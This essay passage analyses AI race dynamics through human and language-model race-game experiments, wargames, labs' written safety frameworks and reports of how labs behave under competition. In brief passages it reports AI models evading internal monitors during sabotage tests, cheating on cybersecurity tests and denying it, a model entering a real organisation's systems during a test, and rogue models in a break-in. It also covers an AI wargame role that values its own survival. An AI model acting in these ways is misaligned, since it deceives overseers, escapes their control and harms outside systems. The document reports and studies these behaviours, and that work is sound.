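After the first round, people chose unsafe work 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference, which is surprising because a player needs much less trust at 90% for safe work to be the better choice.

The researchers had also predicted that participants' attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose unsafe work. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points. Their choice of gamble didn't predict how they raced.

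The rival's previous move did predict unsafe choices. The odds that a player would choose unsafe work were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe as if the rival had just been safe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe work after a safe move by the rival would therefore have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. Players who started with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

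Part of this effect may come from differences between pairs. Some pairs settled into mostly unsafe play and others into mostly safe play, which makes two players' moves look alike even if neither is reacting to the other. When Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for this in another analysis, the estimated effect of the rival's last move on a player who had just played safe fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

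The effect in the paper's title is less certain still. Players who were behind chose unsafe work more often in some situations. When both players had just been safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. But this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it stopped being significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. After their own unsafe moves, players who were ahead chose unsafe work slightly more often, if anything. The effect of a lead is hard to isolate because unsafe work puts players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were taking risks anyway. Earlier experiments on contests give some independent support to the idea that players take more risks when they are behind, since people in them often took more risks when they were unlikely to win.

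An experiment can show causes better than a case study, but only for the factors it varies. This one varied the risk and gave everyone a rival, so it can't show how much safer people would have been without competition. The comparison between risk levels is also imperfect, because Fernández Domingos and Han ran the three groups at different times. South Africans made up 69% of the group with a 10% risk but only 23% of the group with a 60% risk. The three groups don't differ significantly in the analyses that adjust for nationality, age and sex.

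A better test would give some players the same choice between safe and unsafe work but a prize that doesn't depend on who is ahead. In Gan's model of AI labs, that change removes most of the danger.

The stakes were also very different from a lab's, since a setback cost the player a few pounds and hurt nobody else. The players were strangers who couldn't talk to each other, and they had no board, investors or regulator to answer to. Some of these differences would make real labs more careful and others would make them less careful, so the 56% can't be used to estimate how often a lab would cut corners. The more useful result is that many players matched a rival's carelessness even when the risk to themselves was high.

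### Four strategies that might explain the results

To explain these choices, Fernández Domingos and Han used an evolutionary model like the one in *To regulate or not*, in which players copy strategies that earn more. Both models include three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and safe at first and then copying the rival's previous move. Theirs adds a fourth, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move.

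The strategy of always being safe never lasts in this model, because a player who is unsafe once and then copies a safe rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the prize at very little risk. When the maximum risk is 10%, the strategy that spreads is to be unsafe every time. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the rival. At 90%, it is to start safe and then copy the rival, because a win over an unsafe rival is no longer worth the risk.

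If players reliably copy whatever earns more, the model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at 10% and 60%, and almost no unsafe play at 90%. People were far less consistent, so Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying much less reliable in the model to match their behaviour. In the version that fits best, a player who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches to it only 62% of the time.

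With that much noise, the fit is weak evidence for these particular strategies. Players who chose among the four at random would be unsafe exactly half the time, which isn't far from what people did. The link between players' choices and their rivals' previous moves is better evidence for copying, as are many older experiments in which people play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and often copy each other in the same way.

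### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-company race to seven language models. Each model played against copies of itself in 30 races, ten at each level of risk. The researchers compared the models' first five rounds with the human players', then looked for what best predicted each model's later choices.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
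|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None clear |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

Very different behaviour can produce similar averages. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but it hardly responded to its rival's actions. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33% because it was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is closer to what the payoffs reward than anything people did.

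People also varied much more from one another than the models did. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the races by their first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three. A company that used one of these models to simulate its competitors would therefore see a much narrower range of behaviour than people would show.

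The models were also very sensitive to instructions. In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks, on a scale of six levels. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's risk preference, measured by a gamble they chose before the race, made almost no difference to their choices. The two measures aren't equivalent, because the prompt instructed the models how to act, while the gamble only recorded a preference. But the result shows that a model that makes few unsafe choices under a neutral prompt can still make many when prompted to take risks.

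Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies, using only the two OpenAI models:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of companies grew. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe much more often with three companies than with two, but the extra company may not be the reason. Adding companies also changed the round payoffs and lengthened the prompt, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies. The results therefore can't show which race models are right about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

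Being behind had a mixed effect here too. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was first or tied for first. With a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, and it made them 50% of the time when last and 63% when first. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because unsafe choices had put those companies in the lead, a problem that also affects the human experiment.

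It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that isn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about the state of the race after a move and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Such a model can make sensible-looking moves without following the race. Stronger models would probably do better, but Pham and colleagues don't report the same test for them.

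### Neither game lets players attack

In both experiments, players can only choose safe or unsafe work, and neither choice slows the rival down. Choosing unsafe work reduces a safe rival's income by 0.4 points in that round and may keep the rival from winning the prize, but any faster competitor hurts a slower one in this way. The experiments therefore provide evidence about cutting corners but not about sabotage.

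It would be easy to add sabotage to the game. Suppose a player could work safely and also pay some points to push the rival back half a step. In the six-round race above, the follower could do this in each of the last two rounds. It would finish at 6 steps and the leader at 5.5, so the follower would win the 100 points with no chance of a setback. This would beat two rounds of unsafe work as long as each push cost less than:

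- 0.4 points with a maximum risk of 10%
- 9 points with a maximum risk of 60%
- 15 points with a maximum risk of 90%

So the more dangerous it is to cut corners, the more a player will give up to hold the rival back instead. A rule that punished only unsafe work could push competitors toward sabotage. Nobody has published a test of this with the AI race game, but Harbring and Irlenbusch found in other experiments that people sabotage each other to win prizes.

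### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games give players many more options. The best-documented one about AI is Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes people around a table with cards and dice, playing government leaders and company executives as AI becomes more powerful. They represent the United States, China and companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu.

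*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what facilitators learned from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Races between players tended to destabilise the games, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players reached international agreements but repeatedly struggled to maintain them. Company and national interests were also hard to reconcile.

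Cybersecurity was another recurring theme, and the one that bears most directly on the use of AI against rivals. The facilitators considered it critical to how AI development went. Security matters in a game only if somebody might break in, so players had to treat theft and sabotage, which the two laboratory races rule out, as real possibilities.

These findings come from the experience of the people who ran the games, so they are better evidence that something keeps happening than of how often it happens. The design of the game also affects the results. If hacking takes few resources under the rules and usually succeeds, players will hack, and if a treaty is the only way to avoid disaster, the games that end well will be the ones with treaties. Players also don't have to explain a lost quarter to shareholders or risk prison for breaking into a competitor's network, as a real chief executive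 would.

The games can reveal moves that a simple model leaves out. For example, the teams in Armstrong's model can't sign an agreement and then break it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that agreements and their weaknesses came up repeatedly, which suggests that a model of the race should include them.

### Exercises based on AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems that improve themselves lead to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The group also runs an exercise in which players act out what might happen instead. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes a session in which he played the AI. About a dozen people took part, and the other roles included a US president, a chief of staff and a single representative of everyone working on AI safety.

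Each half-hour round represented a few months. Dice rolls determined the AI's goals, and in this session the AI valued its own survival above what was good for humanity. The scenario set how fast the AI became more capable. The exercise explores what people do if AI rapidly improves itself, but because it assumes that speed, it can't help settle whether a small lead between labs would grow into a decisive one.

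Two other sessions show how much the starting roles matter. In one, the US government was competent and very worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and humans easily kept control. In the other, the AIs won easily. China had the cautious government, while the US government and the labs behaved as the players expected them to in real life. China wanted to prevent both a disaster and American dominance, but it had less computing power and little to offer the United States in return for slowing down. Even trading partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China, because they were afraid to oppose the Americans.

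One of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly, and wanted to play again to see whether it could win by pushing harder for a deal early on. China had little time, because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. Two sessions with different players are too few to separate the effect of the roles from that of the players. But the results are consistent with several of the race models, in which restraint by a competitor that is behind achieves little if the leader keeps going.

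In the session with a cautious China, missiles also destroyed data centres and, with them, much of the world's supply of AI chips. Taiwan, which made most of the new chips, became more important because each month's production was now a larger share of what was left. Within one American lab, the outcome of a power struggle depended on who physically controlled the computers and could write the standing instructions for its AIs.

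The format is easy to adapt, so the results also depend on what the organisers want to explore. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a version about animal welfare in which the frontier labs were one of many roles, alongside meat companies, campaigners and the media. The organisers wrote a new starting scenario and asked players to negotiate over four rounds in three hours. Such an exercise can help campaigners prepare, but it isn't designed to measure how likely labs are to act against each other.

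## What labs' written safety rules say about rivals

In the simulation games, players made agreements and then struggled to keep them. Real labs have written down some of their plans, including how they would respond if a rival got ahead or took less care. But a lab usually interprets its own rules and can rewrite them.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

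A lab that meant this promise would have very low enmity in Armstrong's model. If every lab made the same promise and trusted the leader, the others would join the leader and the race would end. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and a lab about to lose has an obvious reason to find fault with the winner.

The Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". That commitment is hard to reconcile with using a model to shut down other labs. None of the later clauses on rivals described below permits this; they deal with how careful a lab must be when others are less careful.

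OpenAI seems to have moved away from its promise to step aside, without formally withdrawing it. The promise was still in the Charter on its website in June 2026, but Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles didn't mention stepping aside for anyone. In that statement, OpenAI calls itself a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago and promises to be open about when and how its principles change.

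### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three AI abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It defines two levels of danger for each. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, which OpenAI must halt until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

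Another lab might release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's own safeguards would then achieve less, because people who wanted to misuse AI could use the other model. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its requirements for that ability, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
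- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other lab's and shares information to support this claim.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without triggering any of the three conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other labs' models already pose. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's look sufficient without any formal change for OpenAI to announce.

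The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. This also weakens the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the other lab, since OpenAI could claim to be doing so without meeting a fixed standard of proof.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. OpenAI named it as the framework California requires and kept the older document for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The promise to halt development and the clause about rivals are in the older document, so breaking them might damage OpenAI's reputation without breaking the law.

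OpenAI began rewriting the older document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November it was still rating new models by the older document's levels, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows. The new text may not keep the clause about rivals.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing, and what replaced it

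Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, started in 2023 with a simpler promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to delay training or deployment until those safeguards were ready, whatever other labs were doing.

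That changed with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks every frontier lab should do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, Anthropic says it will try to advance the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ a lot for AI that can automate research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic thinks any lab with such AI should make a strong case that state-backed hackers couldn't steal it and that not even the lab's chief executive could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models and safeguards, and publish reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It said in its November share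 filing that it had met the threshold for such AI, so the difference already matters.

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic says missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

Part of the old promise survives for the case in which Anthropic is well ahead. It will then delay development and deployment for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that its models are safe. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the limit on this promise, which holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, went through what Anthropic undertakes in different situations:

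| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | To make a strong argument for safety, and delay if necessary |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them |
| A competitor improves on Anthropic's standards | To try to reach the higher standard, without promising to |
| A close competitor has weaker safety measures | Nothing specific |

thezvi thinks the last situation is the most likely, and expects that Anthropic would go ahead as long as it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better than the competitor's. Anthropic's latest public lead lasted only eight days. Its unreleased models might still give it reason to believe it is well ahead, but outsiders would have no way to check.

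The condition fits Armstrong's model, but it also means the promise lapses when the race gets close, which is when the model predicts the most danger.

Anthropic can still choose to pause, which it clarified in version 3.1 after readers found the wording unclear (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.2 gave outsiders more say over how the company reports its risks by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Neither version restored the duty to stop.

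### Marginal and absolute risk

The new policy relies on a distinction between marginal and absolute risk, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defines. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models. Absolute risk is the risk that the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Suppose five labs sell models that would all be equally useful to a terrorist. Taking one off the market would hardly help, because the terrorist could use any of the other four, so each lab's marginal risk is close to zero. Each lab could truthfully say that it adds almost nothing to the danger, even though the five labs together create a high absolute risk.

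Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to keep absolute risk acceptable. It now reports both absolute and marginal risk, and can use a low marginal risk as a reason to go ahead. According to thezvi, Anthropic's board and the Trust have to approve the Risk Report if that reason plays a major part in a decision. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk as low or very low for each of the four dangers it covered, so it had little need for the marginal argument then.

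### Whether a lab should promise to stop alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one careful lab can't make the industry safe. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It admitted in the policy that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

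thezvi objected that many people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions. For example, a researcher might have joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. Even if the new policy is better, that researcher made the choice on the basis of a commitment that no longer exists, and has less reason to trust the next one.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, accepted part of this criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other labs didn't make similar ones. But he agreed that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and he said the company was responsible for that impression.

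Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong argued over how reasonable that impression had been. One commenter quoted an earlier essay about such commitments, which said labs would delay a model if necessary to get safeguards in place. The commenter thought it would be odd if this meant delaying only when other labs did too. But the essay had also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

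How much a lab helps by pausing alone depends on the kind of danger. A lone pause achieves nothing in Polborn's model, and in Gan's it achieves far less than the kind of agreed slowdown that many lab employees have called for. But some harms come from a lab's own models, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI, for example, could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in by not running the test that led to it.

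The argument also assumes that other labs would keep developing AI. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created this problem themselves by stalling regulation for years. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that third-party oversight of all the relevant labs is probably the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. Until then, Anthropic decides whether its own arguments for safety are strong enough.

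### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three American frontier labs took different approaches in the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in February that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This gives DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI, because DeepMind doesn't first have to confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model.

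Meta's framework, also from February 2025, counted an outcome as a danger only if people couldn't already achieve it with existing tools. When a rival releases a powerful model, that model becomes an existing tool, so a danger could drop off Meta's list without Meta changing its rules. OpenAI based its own criteria partly on Meta's, but suggested comparing new models with the tools available in 2021, which keeps the standard from slipping with each new release.

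xAI set numerical limits in August 2025. One was that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. A limit of this kind stays the same whatever rivals release, although the lab can still change it.

### How two careful labs can both lower their standards

Suppose labs A and B both require their models to block 95 out of 100 attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Each lab may relax only if the other has weaker safeguards, and then only to a level slightly stricter than the other's. Attackers can use either model, so they choose whichever is easier to misuse. The numbers are invented, but they show how a single release can lower both labs' standards:

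| What happens | A blocks | B blocks | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs meet the original standard | 95 | 95 | 5 |
| B releases a model with weaker safeguards | 95 | 80 | 20 |
| A relaxes in response | 85 | 80 | 20 |
| B improves, but only to just above A | 85 | 86 | 15 |
| B alone returns to the original standard | 85 | 95 | 15 |
| A alone returns to the original standard | 95 | 86 | 14 |

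When A relaxes its safeguards, nothing gets worse at first because attackers are already using B's model, so A can truthfully say that it has added no marginal risk. The harm comes later, when B improves its safeguards. If A had stayed at 95, B would have had no excuse for stopping at 86, and a full return to 95 would have cut successful attempts to 5 in every 100. Now neither lab can prevent many more attacks by returning to 95 alone, but together they could prevent 10 more in every 100 attempts.

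OpenAI's condition about being more protective than the other lab could prevent this, but only if it applies continuously. Once B blocks 86, A's 85 is no longer stricter, so A has to go up to 87. B then has to go up to 88, and so on until both are back at 95. Both can stay near 85 if each lab checks only once, when it first relaxes, or if the rule only requires each lab to match the other.

The problem gets worse if labs underestimate each other's safeguards. Suppose both labs block 95 of 100 attempts, but each thinks the other blocks 10 fewer than it does. A believes B blocks 85 and drops to 86. B then believes A blocks 76 and drops to 77. A then believes B blocks 67 and drops to 68. After three moves, A lets 32 attempts succeed instead of 5, although each lab thought it was the stricter one. This mistake is fairly easy to make, because labs can't see all of each other's safeguards and a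 lab that wants to relax its own has a reason to assume its rivals' are weak.

Verification would stop this at the first step. If B let A, or an auditor both trusted, test its safeguards, A would learn that B blocks 95 and would have no grounds for relaxing. Public notice works more slowly, because B could prove A wrong only after A announced that it had relaxed because it believed B's safeguards were weak. If B didn't correct the mistake, it would learn from the announcement exactly how far it could lower its own standards.

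Labs would also need to measure their safeguards in the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival can't tell from this whether its own model is stricter, because its tests may be easier or harder. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. That would make it easier to check a lab's claim to be more protective than a rival.

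### The dispute over OpenAI's "critical" level

The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 tested OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

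Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that several experts thought the models involved had met this definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said this was the plain reading. The main model had worked on its own over a weekend, trying different attacks and combining several unknown flaws. But Johnson acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute, because the flaws might not have been severe enough to count. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical.

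In a similar dispute in February, critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity, without safeguards the framework required against a model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability that had not been demonstrated. In both cases, the outcome depended on how OpenAI interpreted the wording of its own framework.

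On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in, as High. It could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, so it paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

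OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra two days later. Astra was the first model to be rated Critical, so OpenAI had not given that rating to the research model that, according to its technical report, drove the break-in.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as a halt. It never stopped all work on Astra and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, so OpenAI could argue that the new controls satisfied the rule. A critic could reply that OpenAI chose the standard itself and confirmed the Critical rating only when it was ready to release the model. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework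 before any model became Critical, but it was still planning the revision two weeks before it gave Astra that rating.

The safeguards had known weaknesses too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra was better at respecting security limits when nobody told it to misbehave. The framework doesn't specify how to weigh these results against each other, so OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, used its own judgement in deciding to release it.

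Still, OpenAI reported expensive delays to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It justified Astra's release by the strength of its own safeguards, and did not claim that a rival's weaker safeguards allowed it to relax them. But the two-week pause followed the break-in, which might have led OpenAI to stop and secure its systems even without a written framework.

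In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was also holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Earlier that month, it had released GPT-6 Cyber, another model at the Critical level, to a small group of vetted customers.

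## How labs have behaved under competition

A lab's own rules usually let it decide when it has tested a model enough. Outsiders can sometimes see how it uses that freedom from how many days it gives testers and what its employees say.

### How long testers get

According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, said in July 2026 that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before its release. He said companies racing to ship had cut this to as little as five days. This is one person's account, and it gives no dates or lab names. It compares a typical testing period in the past with the shortest one now, and EquiStamp has a reason to want more testing time because it sells testing.

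But earlier reports about OpenAI describe something similar. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff.

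In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said it took two months to discover some dangerous abilities. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model from 2025, had less than a week. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster.

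Automation works well for some kinds of testing. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and with enough computers they can do those runs in a day. Automation helps less when a person is trying to talk a model past its safeguards, because they have to see one trick fail before thinking of the next. Testers also have to check the results. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs. At that rate, 30,000 runs would include nearly 3,800 attempts to cheat. The institute also found that models often denied cheating when asked.

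Gonzales (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* that one of Anthropic's models got into a real organisation's systems during a test in January, and that the company did not discover this until August 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Governments may now get more time to test models than private evaluators do. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* reports that an executive order in June set up a voluntary programme in which companies can submit models for a security review 30 days before release. That is six times as long as Canal's shortest window.

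### Faster releases and late system cards

Labs also release models more often than they used to. OpenAI took 14 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but in 2026 it went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under 11 weeks. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Testing may not have shrunk in proportion, because a lab can test several models at once and a small update may need less testing than a new model.

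Labs have sometimes published system cards weeks after a release, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the release was experimental. OpenAI took about as long with its deep research tool, released in February 2025, and published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider the model a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

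A lab may finish its tests on time but publish the document describing them late. Outsiders then can't object before the model is on sale. These cases are only the ones critics happened to notice, so they can't show whether late publication is becoming more common.

### What people inside the labs say

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about how fast the company should go. Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI checks its models for bad intentions partly by reading their written reasoning, and one reason he gave was that the company's evaluations showed this method was becoming less reliable.

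In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". But he also wrote that greatly speeding up such research might not be right for the field collectively. People in charge of a lab's research rarely describe the prisoner's dilemma so directly.

Commercial rivalry was only one of his reasons for continuing. He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems before attackers get in. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed, and he wanted those standards to become mandatory.

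Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, said he was leaving Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

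Gonzales reports that Coxon, who resigned over the race, told the magazine WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies and that he did not think it was currently cutting corners on safety. He feared that even a careful company would later accept more risk rather than fall behind. This is consistent with his other statement if he thinks it is irresponsible to race towards such systems at all, however well a lab tests them.

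The July 2026 letter is broader but gives less information about any one lab. It had 1,134 signatories when it came out, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and passed 1,200 within days. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among them. Nearly half of the first signatories worked at Anthropic, and only 62 at Meta. The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* stresses that they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

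In March 2023, well-known AI researchers and business leaders signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. The pause did not happen, and Axios notes that Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, incorporated his own AI company the same month.

### Amodei's plan for a slower race

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed three steps, which The Indian Express summarised in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman backed the plan and said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also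 endorsed it, but thought companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research.

On 30 November Amodei turned this into an outline for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists what it would require:

- a risk assessment before a lab trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block an unsafe model
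- outside evaluators working inside each lab
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build the next one
- safety thresholds that a lab must meet before going further

Amodei also said that Anthropic was already taking three steps on its own. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. It had stopped releasing new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. It had also barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

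Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days but would like every lab to be required to wait 60 to 90. If Amodei thinks safety requires the longer wait, then Anthropic gives up roughly 46 to 76 days of it because its rivals wouldn't wait too. This is about the closest thing to a lab's own estimate of how much competition weakens its safety precautions. The estimate is rough, since the longer period may be an opening position in a negotiation or may be meant for stronger models than today's.

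### Objections from people who want more speed, and from people who want less

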